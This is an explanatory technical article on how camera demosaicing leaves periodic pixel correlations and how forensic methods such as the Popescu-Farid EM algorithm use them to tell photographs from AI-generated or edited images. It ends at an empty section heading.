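# Demosaicing traces in photographs and the detection of AI-generated and AI-edited images

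## How a camera and an image generator each produce a color picture

A demosaicing trace is a faint, regular pattern of correlations that most digital cameras leave in their photographs. The camera's sensor measures only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera computes the other two colors from neighboring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Computed values correlate more strongly with neighboring values than measured ones do, and this difference repeats across the photograph because the sensor's color filters repeat in a fixed layout. An image generator has no sensor or filters, so it has no physical reason to produce the pattern. Forensic analysts look for the trace to tell photographs from generated images and to find parts of a photograph that someone has replaced. Many images might need such a check, since people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according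 to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

### From light to a raw mosaic

A camera lens focuses the light from each point of a scene onto one point of the sensor, a grid of photodiodes. Each photodiode turns light into electrical charge, and a converter turns the charge into a number. Each photodiode usually corresponds to one pixel of the picture.

The difficulty is color. Photodiodes that can tell one wavelength from another are very hard to fabricate, as Chugunov explains in *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025), so manufacturers put a tiny color filter over each ordinary photodiode. The pixel then records only the light that its filter lets through. This layer of filters is the color filter array, or CFA. The most common one is the Bayer pattern, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. It repeats a tile of 2×2 pixels with two green filters,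 one red and one blue:

```
R G R G
G B G B
R G R G
G B G B
```

Half of the sensor's pixels record green, a quarter record red and a quarter record blue. Green gets twice as many pixels as either red or blue because it contributes most to the brightness that people perceive. The top left pixel of an image can fall on any of the four positions in the tile, and this offset is called the CFA phase.

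What comes off the sensor is a raw image, or raw mosaic, with a single number per pixel. Zhong, Xu and Zou (2026), in *Color Matters*, write it as

Z(i, j) = M_R(i, j)·I_R(i, j) + M_G(i, j)·I_G(i, j) + M_B(i, j)·I_B(i, j) + n(i, j)

Here I_R, I_G and I_B are the red, green and blue light arriving at pixel (i, j), and n is noise. Each M is 1 where the filter has the matching color and 0 elsewhere, so only one of the three products contributes at any pixel. A typical phone records each pixel's value with 10 bits, or 1,024 possible levels; larger cameras use 12 to 14 bits.

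A dedicated chip, the image signal processor (ISP), first corrects the mosaic. It subtracts the small positive value that pixels record even in darkness, fills in broken pixels from their neighbors, and brightens the edges of the frame, where less light arrives. The corrected mosaic still has one number per pixel.

### Demosaicing

Demosaicing turns the one-channel mosaic into three full-size channels. The simplest method in common use, bilinear interpolation, averages the nearest measurements of the missing color. If the green pixels above, below, left and right of a red pixel have the values 118, 122, 120 and 124, the red pixel's green value becomes 121. Its blue value is the average of the four blue pixels at its corners. In the green channel, the four neighbors are acquired pixels, and the pixel with the value 121 is an interpolated one.

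Plain averaging blurs edges. If the red pixel lies just on the dark side of a boundary, green values from the bright side raise its average. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes a common remedy, in which the algorithm compares the red pixel with the red pixels around it and gives less weight to green values that lie in the direction of dissimilar ones. Most cameras use proprietary algorithms that often sharpen the image or remove some noise in the same step, so someone examining a photograph usually doesn't know the exact rule that filled in its colors.

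A 12-megapixel sensor delivers 12 million measurements, while the finished picture holds 36 million color values. The camera computes the other 24 million, or two thirds of the total, including half of the green values and three quarters of both the red and the blue. Each computed value is an estimate tied closely to real measurements one or two pixels away, and this dependence makes the demosaicing trace detectable.

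### From three channels to a finished photograph

The picture now has all three color channels, but it still has the tint of the light source. White balance removes the tint by dividing each channel by the sensor's response to that light. Under a warm lamp, the response might be 1.0 in red, 0.8 in green and 0.5 in blue. A white sheet of paper that the sensor recorded as (200, 160, 100) then becomes (200, 200, 200), a neutral tone.

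Next, the ISP converts the image to a standard color space, because each sensor model has its own filters and so records red, green and blue differently. It multiplies the three values at each pixel by a 3×3 matrix, which makes each new value a weighted sum of the old red, green and blue. Even where the sensor measured red, the new red contains some interpolated green and blue, so the "two thirds" figure describes the image only as it leaves demosaicing. But because the ISP applies the same matrix at every pixel, the mix of measured and interpolated values still repeats with the 2×2 tile.

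Noise reduction smooths out random speckle, typically by averaging pixels that resemble one another. Too much of it blurs the picture. Sharpening exaggerates small differences between neighboring pixels, partly to make up for the softness that the lens and demosaicing introduce (*FreqAdapt*, 2026). The tone curve is a lookup table that replaces each brightness value with another. It adjusts contrast and maps the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 levels onto the 256 levels of an ordinary 8-bit image. Finally, JPEG compression makes the file much smaller by discarding some of the fine detail, and it often stores color at a lower resolution than brightness. The demosaicing trace is itself fine detail, so compression can weaken or erase it.

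Cameras do not all follow this order. *Camera Signal Processing*, a textbook chapter, places noise reduction before demosaicing. Delbracio and colleagues place it after the color steps and add that some ISPs reduce noise twice. The camera documentation in Android's *HAL subsystem* does not specify the order, but it lists demosaicing, color correction and the tone curve as the blocks that an app cannot switch off. Many phones also merge a burst of frames into each photograph, and some now run AI modules that can add detail the lens never resolved, as Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues point out in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026).

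### How a generator outputs pixels

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random numbers and remove noise step by step until an image remains that fits the user's prompt. (Generative adversarial networks, an older family, turn random numbers into an image in a single pass.) Most large systems run this process on a latent, a compact grid of numbers that stands for the image, rather than on pixels. According to *LatentStore* (2026), Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used model families, both produce the latent in 20 to 50 denoising steps and then use a neural network called a decoder to enlarge it into a color picture.

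The decoder is trained together with an encoder that does the reverse. In the Stable Diffusion design, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it, the encoder halves the width and height three times, so a picture of 1,024×1,024 pixels shrinks to a grid of 128×128. The decoder enlarges the grid back to full size, and its last layer outputs red, green and blue together at every pixel.

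Newer designs compress pictures more. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) presents versions that shrink each side by a factor of 16 or 32. One of the 32-fold versions keeps 128 numbers at each grid position, so a picture with 3.1 million color values is reduced to about 131,000 numbers. The decoder has to supply the rest from what it learned in training.

A camera computes most of the values in a picture, and an image generator computes all of them. The position of the computed values matters for forensics. In a photograph, they alternate with measured values in each channel, on a grid fixed by the filters. In the green channel, for example, every second pixel is measured. A generated image has no measured values, so it has no such grid.

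Generated images may still contain the trace, because generators learn from photographs, and most photographs contain it. The Qwen decoder, for instance, is trained partly to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between a real image and its reconstruction, which in principle rewards copying every regularity in the original, including this one. The main reason to expect the trace to be missing is compression. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that aggressive latent compression can discard fine-grained detail, which includes the trace. Zhong and colleagues argue mathematically for a lasting statistical gap between photographs and generated images, but their result holds only if the generator fails to replicate the camera's correlations perfectly, which needs to be checked for each generator.

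Jiang and colleagues show how to convert latent models into ones that output pixels directly, without the usual decoder, partly by training them on real images at the pixel level. The compression argument does not cover such models, so more checking may be needed soon. The argument that generators have no sensor or filters still applies to them.

### The statistical terms

Research on the trace relies on a few measurements that are simple at heart.

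Variance measures how widely a set of values spreads, and is calculated as the average squared distance from the mean. The four pixels 98, 102, 98, 102 have a mean of 100, and each lies 2 away from it, so the variance is 4. Replacing each pixel in such an alternating row with the average of itself and the pixel to its right makes every value 100 and reduces the variance to 0. Bilinear demosaicing also averages pixel values, so it generally lowers variance, though less drastically in real images than in this example.

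Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The neighboring pixel pairs (10, 11), (50, 52) and (90, 88) have a correlation of about 0.999, because the second pixel is bright when the first is. Two unrelated sequences of coin flips would have a correlation near 0. Neighboring pixels correlate strongly in nearly any picture because objects are larger than a pixel, so a high correlation alone is not evidence of a camera. An analyst looks for a correlation that changes with pixel position in a pattern that repeats with the 2×2 tile.

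This is easier to see once the scene content is filtered out. A high-pass residual is what remains of an image after a filter removes the smooth content. A simple filter of this kind subtracts the average of each pixel's neighbors from that pixel. In the row 102, 104, 106, the middle pixel has a residual of 0 because it equals the average of its neighbors. In the row 102, 107, 106, the residual is 3. The interpolated green value of 121 in the earlier example also has a residual of exactly 0 when the average of its four green neighbors is subtracted. A value measured by the sensor at the same spot would rarely equal that average, although sharpening, compression and other later processing can shift the interpolated pixel's residual away from exactly 0.

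A frequency spectrum describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and gives the strength of each. A slow gradient across the sky shows up at low frequencies. A row of pixels with the values 98, 102, 98, 102 completes a cycle every two pixels, which is the fastest alternation a pixel grid can hold. Apart from the row's average brightness, its spectrum therefore has a single peak at the highest frequency. The Bayer tile also repeats every two pixels, so detectors look for its effects at the high end of the spectrum.

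A test's false alarm rate is the share of genuine photographs, or of untouched regions, that it wrongly flags. If it wrongly flags 20 out of 1,000 photographs, the rate is 2%. This rate depends on the threshold, the score above which the test raises an alarm. The area under the curve, or AUC, covers all thresholds at once. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph. Suppose two generated images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two photographs score 0.7 and 0.2. The generated image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A newsroom cannot tell from a high AUC how many genuine photographs it will wrongly flag at the threshold it uses.

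### Two questions to ask of the trace

An analyst can test whether an image as a whole shows the demosaicing trace, or whether one region differs from the rest. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) distinguishes these global and local tests and lists demosaicing as one of the few traces that can be used for both.

In the global test, a missing trace is evidence that the image is "non-native", meaning that it did not come straight from a camera. Non-native images include generated ones, but also screenshots, drawings, and genuine photographs that someone has resized. The test also requires an outside standard for how strong the trace should be in an ordinary photograph.

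The local test can compare a region with the rest of the picture. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) describes how editing disturbs the periodic pattern locally, and how a patch pasted in from another camera model can carry a different pattern that looks out of place. Even a patch from the same camera may have the wrong CFA phase. But the comparison works only if the surrounding photograph still has a readable trace. A fully generated image may lack the trace throughout, in which case no region stands out.

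## Why interpolation leaves a periodic pattern

Both tests work because averaging lowers variance. Demosaicing puts averages at fixed positions in the picture, so pixel-to-pixel variation rises and falls with the 2×2 tile.

### Variance at acquired and interpolated pixels

Take the green channel under bilinear interpolation, and suppose that the measured values are independent of one another, each with variance σ². The acquired pixels lie like the black squares of a chessboard. On each white square the camera writes the average of the four black neighbors a, b, c and d. Multiplying a value by 1/4 multiplies its variance by 1/16, and the variances of independent values add up, so

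Var[(a + b + c + d)/4] = 4 · σ²/16 = σ²/4

An interpolated pixel therefore has a quarter of the variance of an acquired one. The scene in a real photograph varies far more than this, so an analyst first applies a high-pass filter. The filter used here has a weight of −4 at the center and 1 at each of the four neighbors, which is the earlier neighbor-averaging filter multiplied by −4.

An interpolated pixel equals the average of its four neighbors, so the output there is always 0, and its variance is 0 too.

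At an acquired pixel with the value g, all four neighbors are interpolated, and each contains g with a weight of 1/4. Their sum contains g once. It also contains the four acquired pixels diagonal to g with a weight of 1/2, because each of them touches two of the four neighbors, and the four acquired pixels two steps away along the row and column with a weight of 1/4. Subtracting 4g leaves

−3g + ½ · (four diagonal pixels) + ¼ · (four pixels two steps away)

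The variance is the sum of the squared weights times σ²:

(9 + 4 · 1/4 + 4 · 1/16) · σ² = 41σ²/4

Here is a piece of a small made-up green channel from Bammey, Grompone von Gioi and Morel (2021), in *Image Forgeries Detection through Mosaic Analysis*, with the interpolated values in parentheses:

```
(139)  240  (154)   16   (94)
  92  (131)  168   (76)   72
 (85)   24  (100)   48  (102)
  60  (107)  160   (68)   64
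 (92)  184  (125)    0   (50)
```

The 100 in the middle is the average of 168, 24, 48 and 160. (The interpolated values on the border also depend on pixels outside the piece.) Applying the filter to the inner nine pixels gives

```
   0   −211     0
 327      0   154
   0   −240     0
```

The zeros fall on the interpolated pixels. The twelve measured values have a variance of about 5,311, so the formula predicts a variance of 41/4 × 5,311, or roughly 54,400, at the acquired pixels. The average square of the four outputs is about 58,200, though with only four pixels, such close agreement is partly luck.

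The factor 41/4 depends on the assumption of independence, but the zeros do not. Neighboring points in a real scene have similar brightness, and on a smooth wall the filter's output is close to 0 at the acquired pixels too. The remaining output there comes from sensor noise, which fits the assumption much better because each photodiode produces its own. Demosaicing then correlates the noise of neighboring pixels. According to *Natural Steganography in JPEG Domain with a Linear Development Pipeline* (2020), demosaicing emphasizes the slowly varying part of the noise, consistently across methods. An area so bright that every pixel reads 255 has no detail or noise, so it has no trace.

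Rounding can change a stored average by up to half a brightness level, so the filter's output at an interpolated pixel can be anywhere from −2 to 2.

Red and blue have a slightly more complex pattern because the sensor measures each of them only once per tile. A missing red value is the average of two or four measured ones, depending on its position. By the same calculation, the filter output has variance 5σ² at measured pixels, 3σ²/4 at pixels halfway between two measured ones, and 0 at pixels in the middle of four.

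### A model for one row of pixels

Bilinear interpolation is only one possible rule. Ferrara, Bianchi and colleagues (2012), in *Image Forgery Localization via Fine-Grained Analysis of CFA Artifacts*, give a more general model for a single row of the green channel. Number the pixels so that the sensor measured those at even positions x. After demosaicing, the row is

s(x) = G(x) for even x
s(x) = Σ_u h_u · G(x + u) for odd x

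The weights h_u form the interpolation kernel. They are nonzero only for odd u, since the measured pixels lie at odd distances from an interpolated one. The analyst predicts every pixel from its neighbors with a second set of weights, k_u, that is also nonzero only for odd u. The prediction error is

e(x) = s(x) − Σ_u k_u · s(x + u)

If both sets of weights add up to 1, the error has a mean of 0. Its variance takes just two values:

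even x: σ² · [(1 − Σ_u k_u h_−u)² + Σ_t≠0 (Σ_u k_u h_t−u)²]
odd x: σ² · Σ_u (h_u − k_u)²

If an analyst knows the camera's interpolation kernel h and sets k equal to it, the variance at odd positions becomes 0. With weights of 1/2 on the two adjacent pixels, the variance at even positions is 3σ²/8.

The analyst usually has to guess the camera's kernel. Suppose the camera uses a smoother kernel, with weights of 9/16 on the adjacent pixels and −1/16 on those three steps away, while the analyst still predicts with 1/2 and 1/2. The variance of the prediction error at odd positions rises from 0 to 0.016σ², and at even positions it is 0.318σ², about twenty times as much. A rough guess can therefore be good enough, but the gap narrows as the guess gets worse, and the formulas don't guarantee that the acquired pixels will have the larger error.

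The model is based on work on resized images. As Ferrara and colleagues explain, Kirchner had shown that when software enlarges a signal by interpolation, the variance of the prediction error repeats with the spacing of the original samples. Demosaicing green along a row is one case of this, with the original samples two pixels apart. A periodic error variance alone doesn't prove demosaicing, because enlarging a picture can also produce one.

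The model assumes that demosaicing leaves measured values unchanged, which Ferrara and colleagues say is usually true. It also assumes that the camera interpolates each color separately with a fixed linear filter, which they concede is often false. The value of σ² also depends on the content of the picture. Grass has a larger prediction error than sky at both kinds of pixel, so the method has to compare acquired and interpolated pixels in the same small area.

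### The pattern as a frequency

The same effect can be described in terms of waves. Each wave's frequency is a pair of numbers, one for each direction, where π means one full cycle every two pixels. The chessboard pattern has frequency (π, π).

Sampling green on a chessboard means multiplying the full green image by a mask of ones and zeros. Zhong and colleagues write the mask as

M_G(i, j) = ½ · [1 + cos(πi + πj)]

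The cosine is 1 where i + j is even and −1 where it is odd. The first term keeps half of the image as it was. The second multiplies the other half by an alternating sign, which moves every wave in it by (π, π). If S is the spectrum of the scene, the spectrum of the sampled channel is

S_raw(ω_i, ω_j) = ½ · S(ω_i, ω_j) + ½ · S(ω_i − π, ω_j − π)

The shifted copy is called an alias. In a flat patch of brightness 120, sampling leaves 120 and 0 on alternate pixels, which is an average of 60 plus a chessboard pattern that alternates between +60 and −60. The first term of the formula gives the average and the second gives the chessboard. If the green filters are on the other diagonal of the tile, the second term has a minus sign, so the sign shows part of the CFA phase.

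Demosaicing has to remove the alias. Alleysson, Süsstrunk and Hérault (2005) show that bilinear interpolation amounts to a single filter applied after filling the missing pixels with zeros. For green, the filter has a weight of 1 at the center and 1/4 at each of the four neighbors. A wave of frequency (ω_i, ω_j) in the scene then comes out with these strengths:

at its own frequency: ½ · [1 + ½(cos ω_i + cos ω_j)]
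as an alias: ½ · [1 − ½(cos ω_i + cos ω_j)]

For a flat patch, both cosines are 1, so the patch keeps its full strength and the alias vanishes. For fine vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels, one cosine is 0 and the other is 1, so three quarters of the wave's amplitude stays at the original frequency and one quarter remains as an alias. In the picture, the stripes have full contrast at the acquired pixels and half contrast at the interpolated ones, so the alias and the alternating variance describe the same effect.

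A demosaicing algorithm that removed the alias perfectly would leave no trace of this kind, and an algorithm can come close when the content is smooth. When Alleysson and colleagues blurred a test image before sampling it, bilinear interpolation rebuilt it without visible artifacts. Lens blur similarly smooths the out-of-focus background of a photograph. But it cannot smooth the sensor noise, which enters after the light passes through the lens, so even a blurred background may carry the trace in its noise.

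Red and blue are sampled more sparsely than green, and their masks create three copies of the spectrum, each with a weight of 1/4, centered at (π, 0), (0, π) and (π, π). These copies lie closer to the original spectrum and are harder to remove without losing real detail.

### Correlations between the color channels

Interpolating each color separately leaves colored fringes along edges. Most algorithms therefore assume that within an object the colors rise and fall together. *Demosaicking* (Gunturk, Glotzbach and colleagues, 2005) describes the common procedure. The camera fills in green first, since green has the most measurements. It then subtracts green from red wherever it measured red, interpolates these differences, and adds green back.

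Suppose the camera measured red values of 100 and 110 at two pixels where the interpolated green values are 120 and 126. Red minus green is −20 and −16, which averages to −18. If the measured green at the pixel between them is 130, the interpolated red there is 130 − 18 = 112. Averaging the two red values would have given 105. The extra 7 comes from green, which is 7 higher at that pixel than the average of its two neighbors.

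In general, with L for the interpolation and R̂ for the completed red channel,

R̂ = G + L(R − G), so R̂ − L(R) = G − L(G)

Demosaicing copies green's fine detail into red and blue, adding it to what each channel gets from its own interpolation. Lin, Li and Hu, in *Exposing Image Forgery Through the Detection of Contrast Enhancement*, write this as R_h ≈ G_h ≈ B_h, where h marks the high-frequency part of each channel. They plotted the high-frequency values of 100 uncompressed camera photographs as points in three dimensions, one axis per color, and the points clustered tightly around the line where all three values are equal.

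This correlation is weaker evidence of a camera than it seems, because red, green and blue detail already resemble one another in most scenes. Demosaicing algorithms rely on that resemblance when they copy detail from green. The edge of a white cup against a dark table is equally sharp in all three colors, and a good image generator will reproduce that. As with neighboring pixels, the evidence specific to demosaicing is how the correlation changes with position in the tile.

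### Edge-adaptive and neural demosaicing

The calculations so far used one fixed rule for every pixel, but an edge-adaptive algorithm changes the rule with the image content. In a simple version that Gunturk and colleagues describe, the camera compares the difference between the left and right green neighbors with the difference between the upper and lower ones, and averages the pair that differs less. Say the neighbors are 118 on the left, 40 on the right, 120 above and 122 below. The camera averages the vertical pair and records 121, whereas the average of all four is 100. The four-neighbor filter then gives 400 − 484 = −84 instead of 0. A filter that used only the upper and lower neighbors would still give 0, but the analyst doesn't know which direction the camera used at each pixel.

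A better-known method, by Hamilton and Adams, also corrects green with red. At a red pixel R₅, with green neighbors G₄ and G₆ and the next red pixels R₃ and R₇ in the same row, the horizontal version is

Ĝ₅ = (G₄ + G₆)/2 + (2R₅ − R₃ − R₇)/4

The correction restores detail that averaging loses, but it also adds the noise of three more measurements. If the noise is independent with variance σ² in every color, the interpolated value has a variance of σ²/2 + 3σ²/8 = 7σ²/8, close to the σ² of a measured pixel. If the camera always interpolates horizontally, at blue pixels as well as red ones, the four-neighbor filter has an output variance of 11.5σ² at acquired pixels and 10σ² at interpolated ones. Under bilinear interpolation, these variances were 10.25σ² and 0. The period is unchanged, but the two variances are now so close that measuring the difference takes many pixels or a predictor closer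 to the camera's actual rule.

Some algorithms reverse the pattern. Bammey and colleagues studied intermediate values, meaning pixel values that are neither higher than all four neighbors nor lower than all four. Bilinear interpolation always produces intermediate values. In the full 8×8 grid behind the example above, 18 of the 20 intermediate green values are at interpolated pixels. Bammey and colleagues demosaiced 15 raw photographs with seven algorithms from LibRaw, an open-source program library. For five of the algorithms, counting intermediate values identified the correct green diagonal in all 15 photographs. It gave the wrong diagonal in all 15 with AAHD and in 12 with DHT, because these two algorithms leave more intermediate values at the measured pixels. Those photographs still had a regular pattern, but an analyst who expected the usual direction would have misread the CFA phase.

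Neural networks depart further from the linear model. *Deep Demosaicing for Edge Implementation* (2019) describes networks that remove noise and demosaic in one step, which can change the measured values as well as fill in the missing ones. Networks may also be designed to copy detail between colors. *Channel-by-Channel Demosaicking Networks with Embedded Spectral Correlation* (2019) presents three small networks, two of which reconstruct the differences between green and the other colors instead of red and blue themselves.

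A demosaicing network still starts from a mosaic with a fixed layout, and it has more information about green at a green pixel than at a red one. Its output therefore probably depends on pixel position, but no formula gives the strength or form of that dependence. *Structural Guidance for Unified Joint Demosaicing and Denoising* (2026) warns that the output may contain plausible but inaccurate fine detail where the mosaic is very noisy or too coarse for the scene, and advises against treating such images as unqualified forensic evidence.

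### What the later stages do to the pattern

After demosaicing, the image passes through the rest of the ISP. Whether a stage preserves the trace depends mostly on whether it works on each pixel alone or mixes neighboring pixels. The table gives the variance of a green value, in units of σ², after bilinear interpolation and one further step. It assumes independent noise of equal strength in all three colors.

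| Step after demosaicing | Acquired pixel | Interpolated pixel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| White balance, gain of 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 4 |
| Color matrix: 1.6 × green − 0.4 × red − 0.2 × blue | 2.66 | 0.72 or 0.81 | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Tone curve where its slope is 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 4 |
| Smoothing: half the pixel plus an eighth of each neighbor | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Sharpening: add the pixel's difference from its neighbors' average | 3.14 | 0.25 | 12.6 |

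White balance multiplies every value in a channel by the same number, so it preserves the ratio exactly. If red gets a larger gain than green, their fine details become proportional instead of equal, but stay just as strongly correlated. This changes when the gain pushes bright values past the maximum of 255. Lin and colleagues point out that cutting these values off disturbs the match between the channels, and where all the pixels in an area reach 255, the variance pattern disappears as well.

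The tone curve also treats each pixel separately, but it is not a straight line. Where neighboring values are similar, the curve is almost straight between them, so an interpolated value stays close to the average of its neighbors. At strong edges, this relation breaks. Take the curve 255 · √(v/255), which brightens dark tones. In the earlier example, the green neighbors 118, 122, 120 and 124 average 121. After the curve is applied to all five values, the interpolated one differs from the average of its neighbors by less than 0.01. At a sharp edge with neighbors of 20, 220, 20 and 220, the interpolated 120 becomes 175, while the converted neighbors average 154.

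The tone curve also weakens the correlation between the color channels. If an object is bright in red and dark in green, the curve has a different slope at each of those levels, so the same fine detail comes out with different strengths in the two channels. Lin and colleagues used this to find contrast changes made after a photograph leaves the camera. In blocks of 128×128 pixels, they caught around 95% of the changes with a false alarm rate below 5%. Their unaltered photographs came from commercial cameras, which had presumably already applied a tone curve, yet the channels still matched well. An ordinary in-camera curve evidently leaves much of the correlation in place.

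Noise reduction weakens the pattern more than any other step in the table. Smoothing mixes each acquired pixel with its interpolated neighbors, which makes the two kinds more alike. In frequency terms, the filter in the table removes a wave at (π, π) and weakens everything near it. Real noise reduction often averages over a wider area and can weaken the pattern more. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of itself and its neighbors, can reverse the pattern. When Bammey and colleagues applied one to their 8×8 grid, most of the intermediate values (16 of 29) ended up at the measured positions. On photographs, the same filter reversed the green diagonal that their method reported.

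The pattern is affected by whether noise is removed before or after demosaicing. *A New Approach of Improving CFA Image for Digital Camera's* (2012) proposes removing noise from the raw mosaic by treating the measurements under each type of filter as a small grayscale image. Smoothing at that stage cannot mix acquired pixels with interpolated ones, because no pixels have been interpolated yet. Demosaicing then imposes its pattern on the denoised values, but less noise remains to carry the pattern, and rounding may hide it in smooth areas.

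Noise that enters after demosaicing, by contrast, adds the same variance at every pixel and so pulls the ratio toward 1. It takes a fair amount of noise to hide the pattern. Bammey and colleagues could still identify it in most cases after adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Sharpening is the only step in the table that strengthens the contrast. Under bilinear interpolation, an interpolated pixel equals the average of its neighbors, so sharpening leaves it unchanged. An acquired pixel usually differs from its neighbors, and sharpening increases the difference. Afterwards, the interpolated pixel no longer equals the average of its sharpened neighbors, so the filter output there is no longer exactly zero, but the period remains. Sharpening that acts only on edges will strengthen the pattern only there.

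A phone may apply several of these steps with settings that vary across the picture, as well as steps not listed in the table. In portrait mode, for example, software blurs the background and leaves the subject sharp. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) notes that such modes use long, partly opaque processing chains that differ significantly from the camera models on which demosaicing analysis relies.

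## Testing a whole image for the trace

An analyst with a single file usually knows neither the camera's interpolation rule nor which pixels the camera filled in. Two classical algorithms address this problem. The older estimates both unknowns from the picture itself, while the newer applies the same simple high-pass filter to every picture and relies on averaging over a great many pixels. Both date from the 2000s, when the synthetic pictures that concerned analysts came from 3D rendering software.

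### Estimating the rule and the pixels together

The older algorithm was one of five techniques for finding altered images that Popescu proposed in a 2004 doctoral thesis, *Statistical Tools for Digital Image Forensics*. Popescu and the thesis adviser, Hany Farid, published it in 2005 in *Exposing Digital Forgeries in Color Filter Array Interpolated Images*. Farid describes the problem as circular in *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection*, because in practice analysts know neither which pixels the camera interpolated nor the rule it used, and knowing either would make the other easy to work out.

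Expectation-maximization (EM), a general statistical method, can estimate both the interpolation rule and which pixels were interpolated when neither is known. It starts with a guess at the rule, uses it to estimate how likely each pixel is to have been interpolated, and then uses those probabilities to improve the rule. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

The algorithm handles each color channel separately. As in the one-row model of the previous section, it predicts every pixel from its neighbors with a set of weights k, and the prediction error is

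e(x, y) = s(x, y) − Σ_u,v k_u,v · s(x + u, y + v)

The sum leaves out the pixel itself, which would otherwise predict itself perfectly. In a 5×5 neighborhood, that leaves 24 unknown weights.

At an interpolated pixel, the error should be small. The algorithm treats it as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation τ, so its probability density is

P(e) = exp(−e²/2τ²) / (τ√(2π))

An acquired pixel, in this model, could have any of the 256 brightness levels with equal probability. If the two kinds of pixel are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular pixel is interpolated:

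w = P(e) / (P(e) + 1/256)

The expectation step computes w for every pixel. The maximization step then finds the weights k that minimize Σ w · e². This is least-squares fitting in which pixels that are more likely to be interpolated count for more. The same step updates τ² to the average squared error, also weighted by w.

Take a made-up row of green values, with the interpolated ones in parentheses:

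```
100  (140)  180  (120)  60  (130)  200  (140)  80
```

To keep the example short, suppose that both adjacent pixels have the same weight. The correct value is 0.5, and the algorithm starts from a poor guess of 0.45, with τ = 15. For the seven inner pixels, the first expectation step gives

| Pixel value | (140) | 180 | (120) | 60 | (130) | 200 | (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 14 | 63 | 12 | −52.5 | 13 | 78.5 | 14 |
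| Probability of being interpolated | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The guess produces errors at every pixel, but they are much larger at the acquired pixels, so those pixels have almost no effect on the next fit. The maximization step moves the weight from 0.45 to 0.499 and reduces τ to about 4.4. In the second round, the interpolated pixels have a probability of about 0.96 and the acquired ones practically 0.

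In the red channel, the bilinear rule varies with a pixel's position in the tile, but one set of weights fits every position: 1/2 for each of the four adjacent pixels and −1/4 for each of the four diagonal ones. Suppose four measured red pixels are 10 and 20 in the upper row and 30 and 50 in the lower. Bilinear interpolation gives 15, 20, 35 and 40 at the midpoints of the sides of this square and 27.5 at its center. The weights predict the center value exactly, as ½ · (15 + 20 + 35 + 40) − ¼ · (10 + 20 + 30 + 50) = 27.5. An edge-adaptive algorithm doesn't follow one set of weights everywhere, so EM can only find a compromise.

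### Reading the probability map

The probabilities w form an image called the probability map. Ideally, the green map is a chessboard, with values near 1 at interpolated pixels and near 0 at acquired ones, and its frequency spectrum has a strong peak at (π, π). In the red and blue maps, three of every four pixels have values near 1, which produces three weaker peaks, at (π, 0), (0, π) and (π, π).

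The test still needs a threshold for how strong a peak must be. A later reimplementation, *Popescu–Farid CFA Interpolation Forensics (End-to-End)*, compares the spectrum of each map with that of an ideal map for the Bayer pattern. It sets the threshold using images known to lack the trace, so that almost none of them pass. By default, it accepts an area as authentic if any one of the three channels passes. This helps when compression has damaged the other channels, but it also makes an image without the trace more likely to pass.

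Popescu and Farid had already used EM to find resized pictures, and the method can confuse resizing with demosaicing. When software doubles the size of a picture by averaging, as in one of Farid's examples, the spectrum has peaks at the same high frequencies as a demosaiced picture's. In this case, an analyst can use the green channel to distinguish the two. Demosaicing leaves a chessboard of original green pixels, while doubling leaves only one original pixel in four, which adds peaks at (π, 0) and (0, π).

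Acquired pixels in smooth areas such as a clear sky are also easy to predict, so the algorithm may rate them as interpolated too, and the map turns bright all over. Errors can also come from the estimated rule. Bammey, Grompone von Gioi and Morel warn in *Reliable Demosaicing Detection for Image Forensics* that such estimates tend to be biased toward one of the four CFA phases. In their earlier method, chance variation in the fit could make one phase look best in an image that had never been demosaiced.

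The algorithm also had an easier task in 2005 than it would now. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) notes that demosaicing algorithms were simpler then, and so easier to detect.

### What the weights reveal about the camera

EM produces estimated interpolation weights along with the map. Since manufacturers use different demosaicing algorithms, the weights might help identify the camera. Bayram, Sencar and Memon (2006), in *Identifying Digital Cameras Using CFA Interpolation*, tested this with two 2-megapixel cameras, a Sony and a Nikon. They took 140 pictures with each camera, using the same scenes for both so that a classifier could not distinguish the cameras by subject matter. The classifier used the weights and the positions and heights of the spectral peaks from pieces of 75×75 pixels. After training on a third of the pictures, it identified the correct camera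 for 89.3% of the rest when EM used a 3×3 neighborhood and 95.7% when EM used a 5×5 neighborhood, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement suggests that these cameras interpolated from more than the immediately adjacent pixels.

With a Canon as a third camera, accuracy fell to 83.3%. Bayram and colleagues then added measurements from smooth areas, where they expected even elaborate algorithms to revert to simple averaging. They used Andrew Gallagher's earlier method, which tests for periodic variance in the second differences along each row. The smooth-area measurements alone gave 74.3% accuracy, but combining them with the original measurements gave 96%.

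Results on three cameras don't show that the method could pick one model out of hundreds. The pictures were also finished files, some of them downloaded from the internet, so differences in sharpening or compression may have helped the classifier. But the weights evidently carry more information than whether a picture was demosaiced. Bayram and colleagues acknowledge that heavy compression removes this extra information. Bammey and colleagues describe later work by Chen and Stamm that combined many partial models instead of seeking a single formula for each camera's rule.

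### A score from one filter

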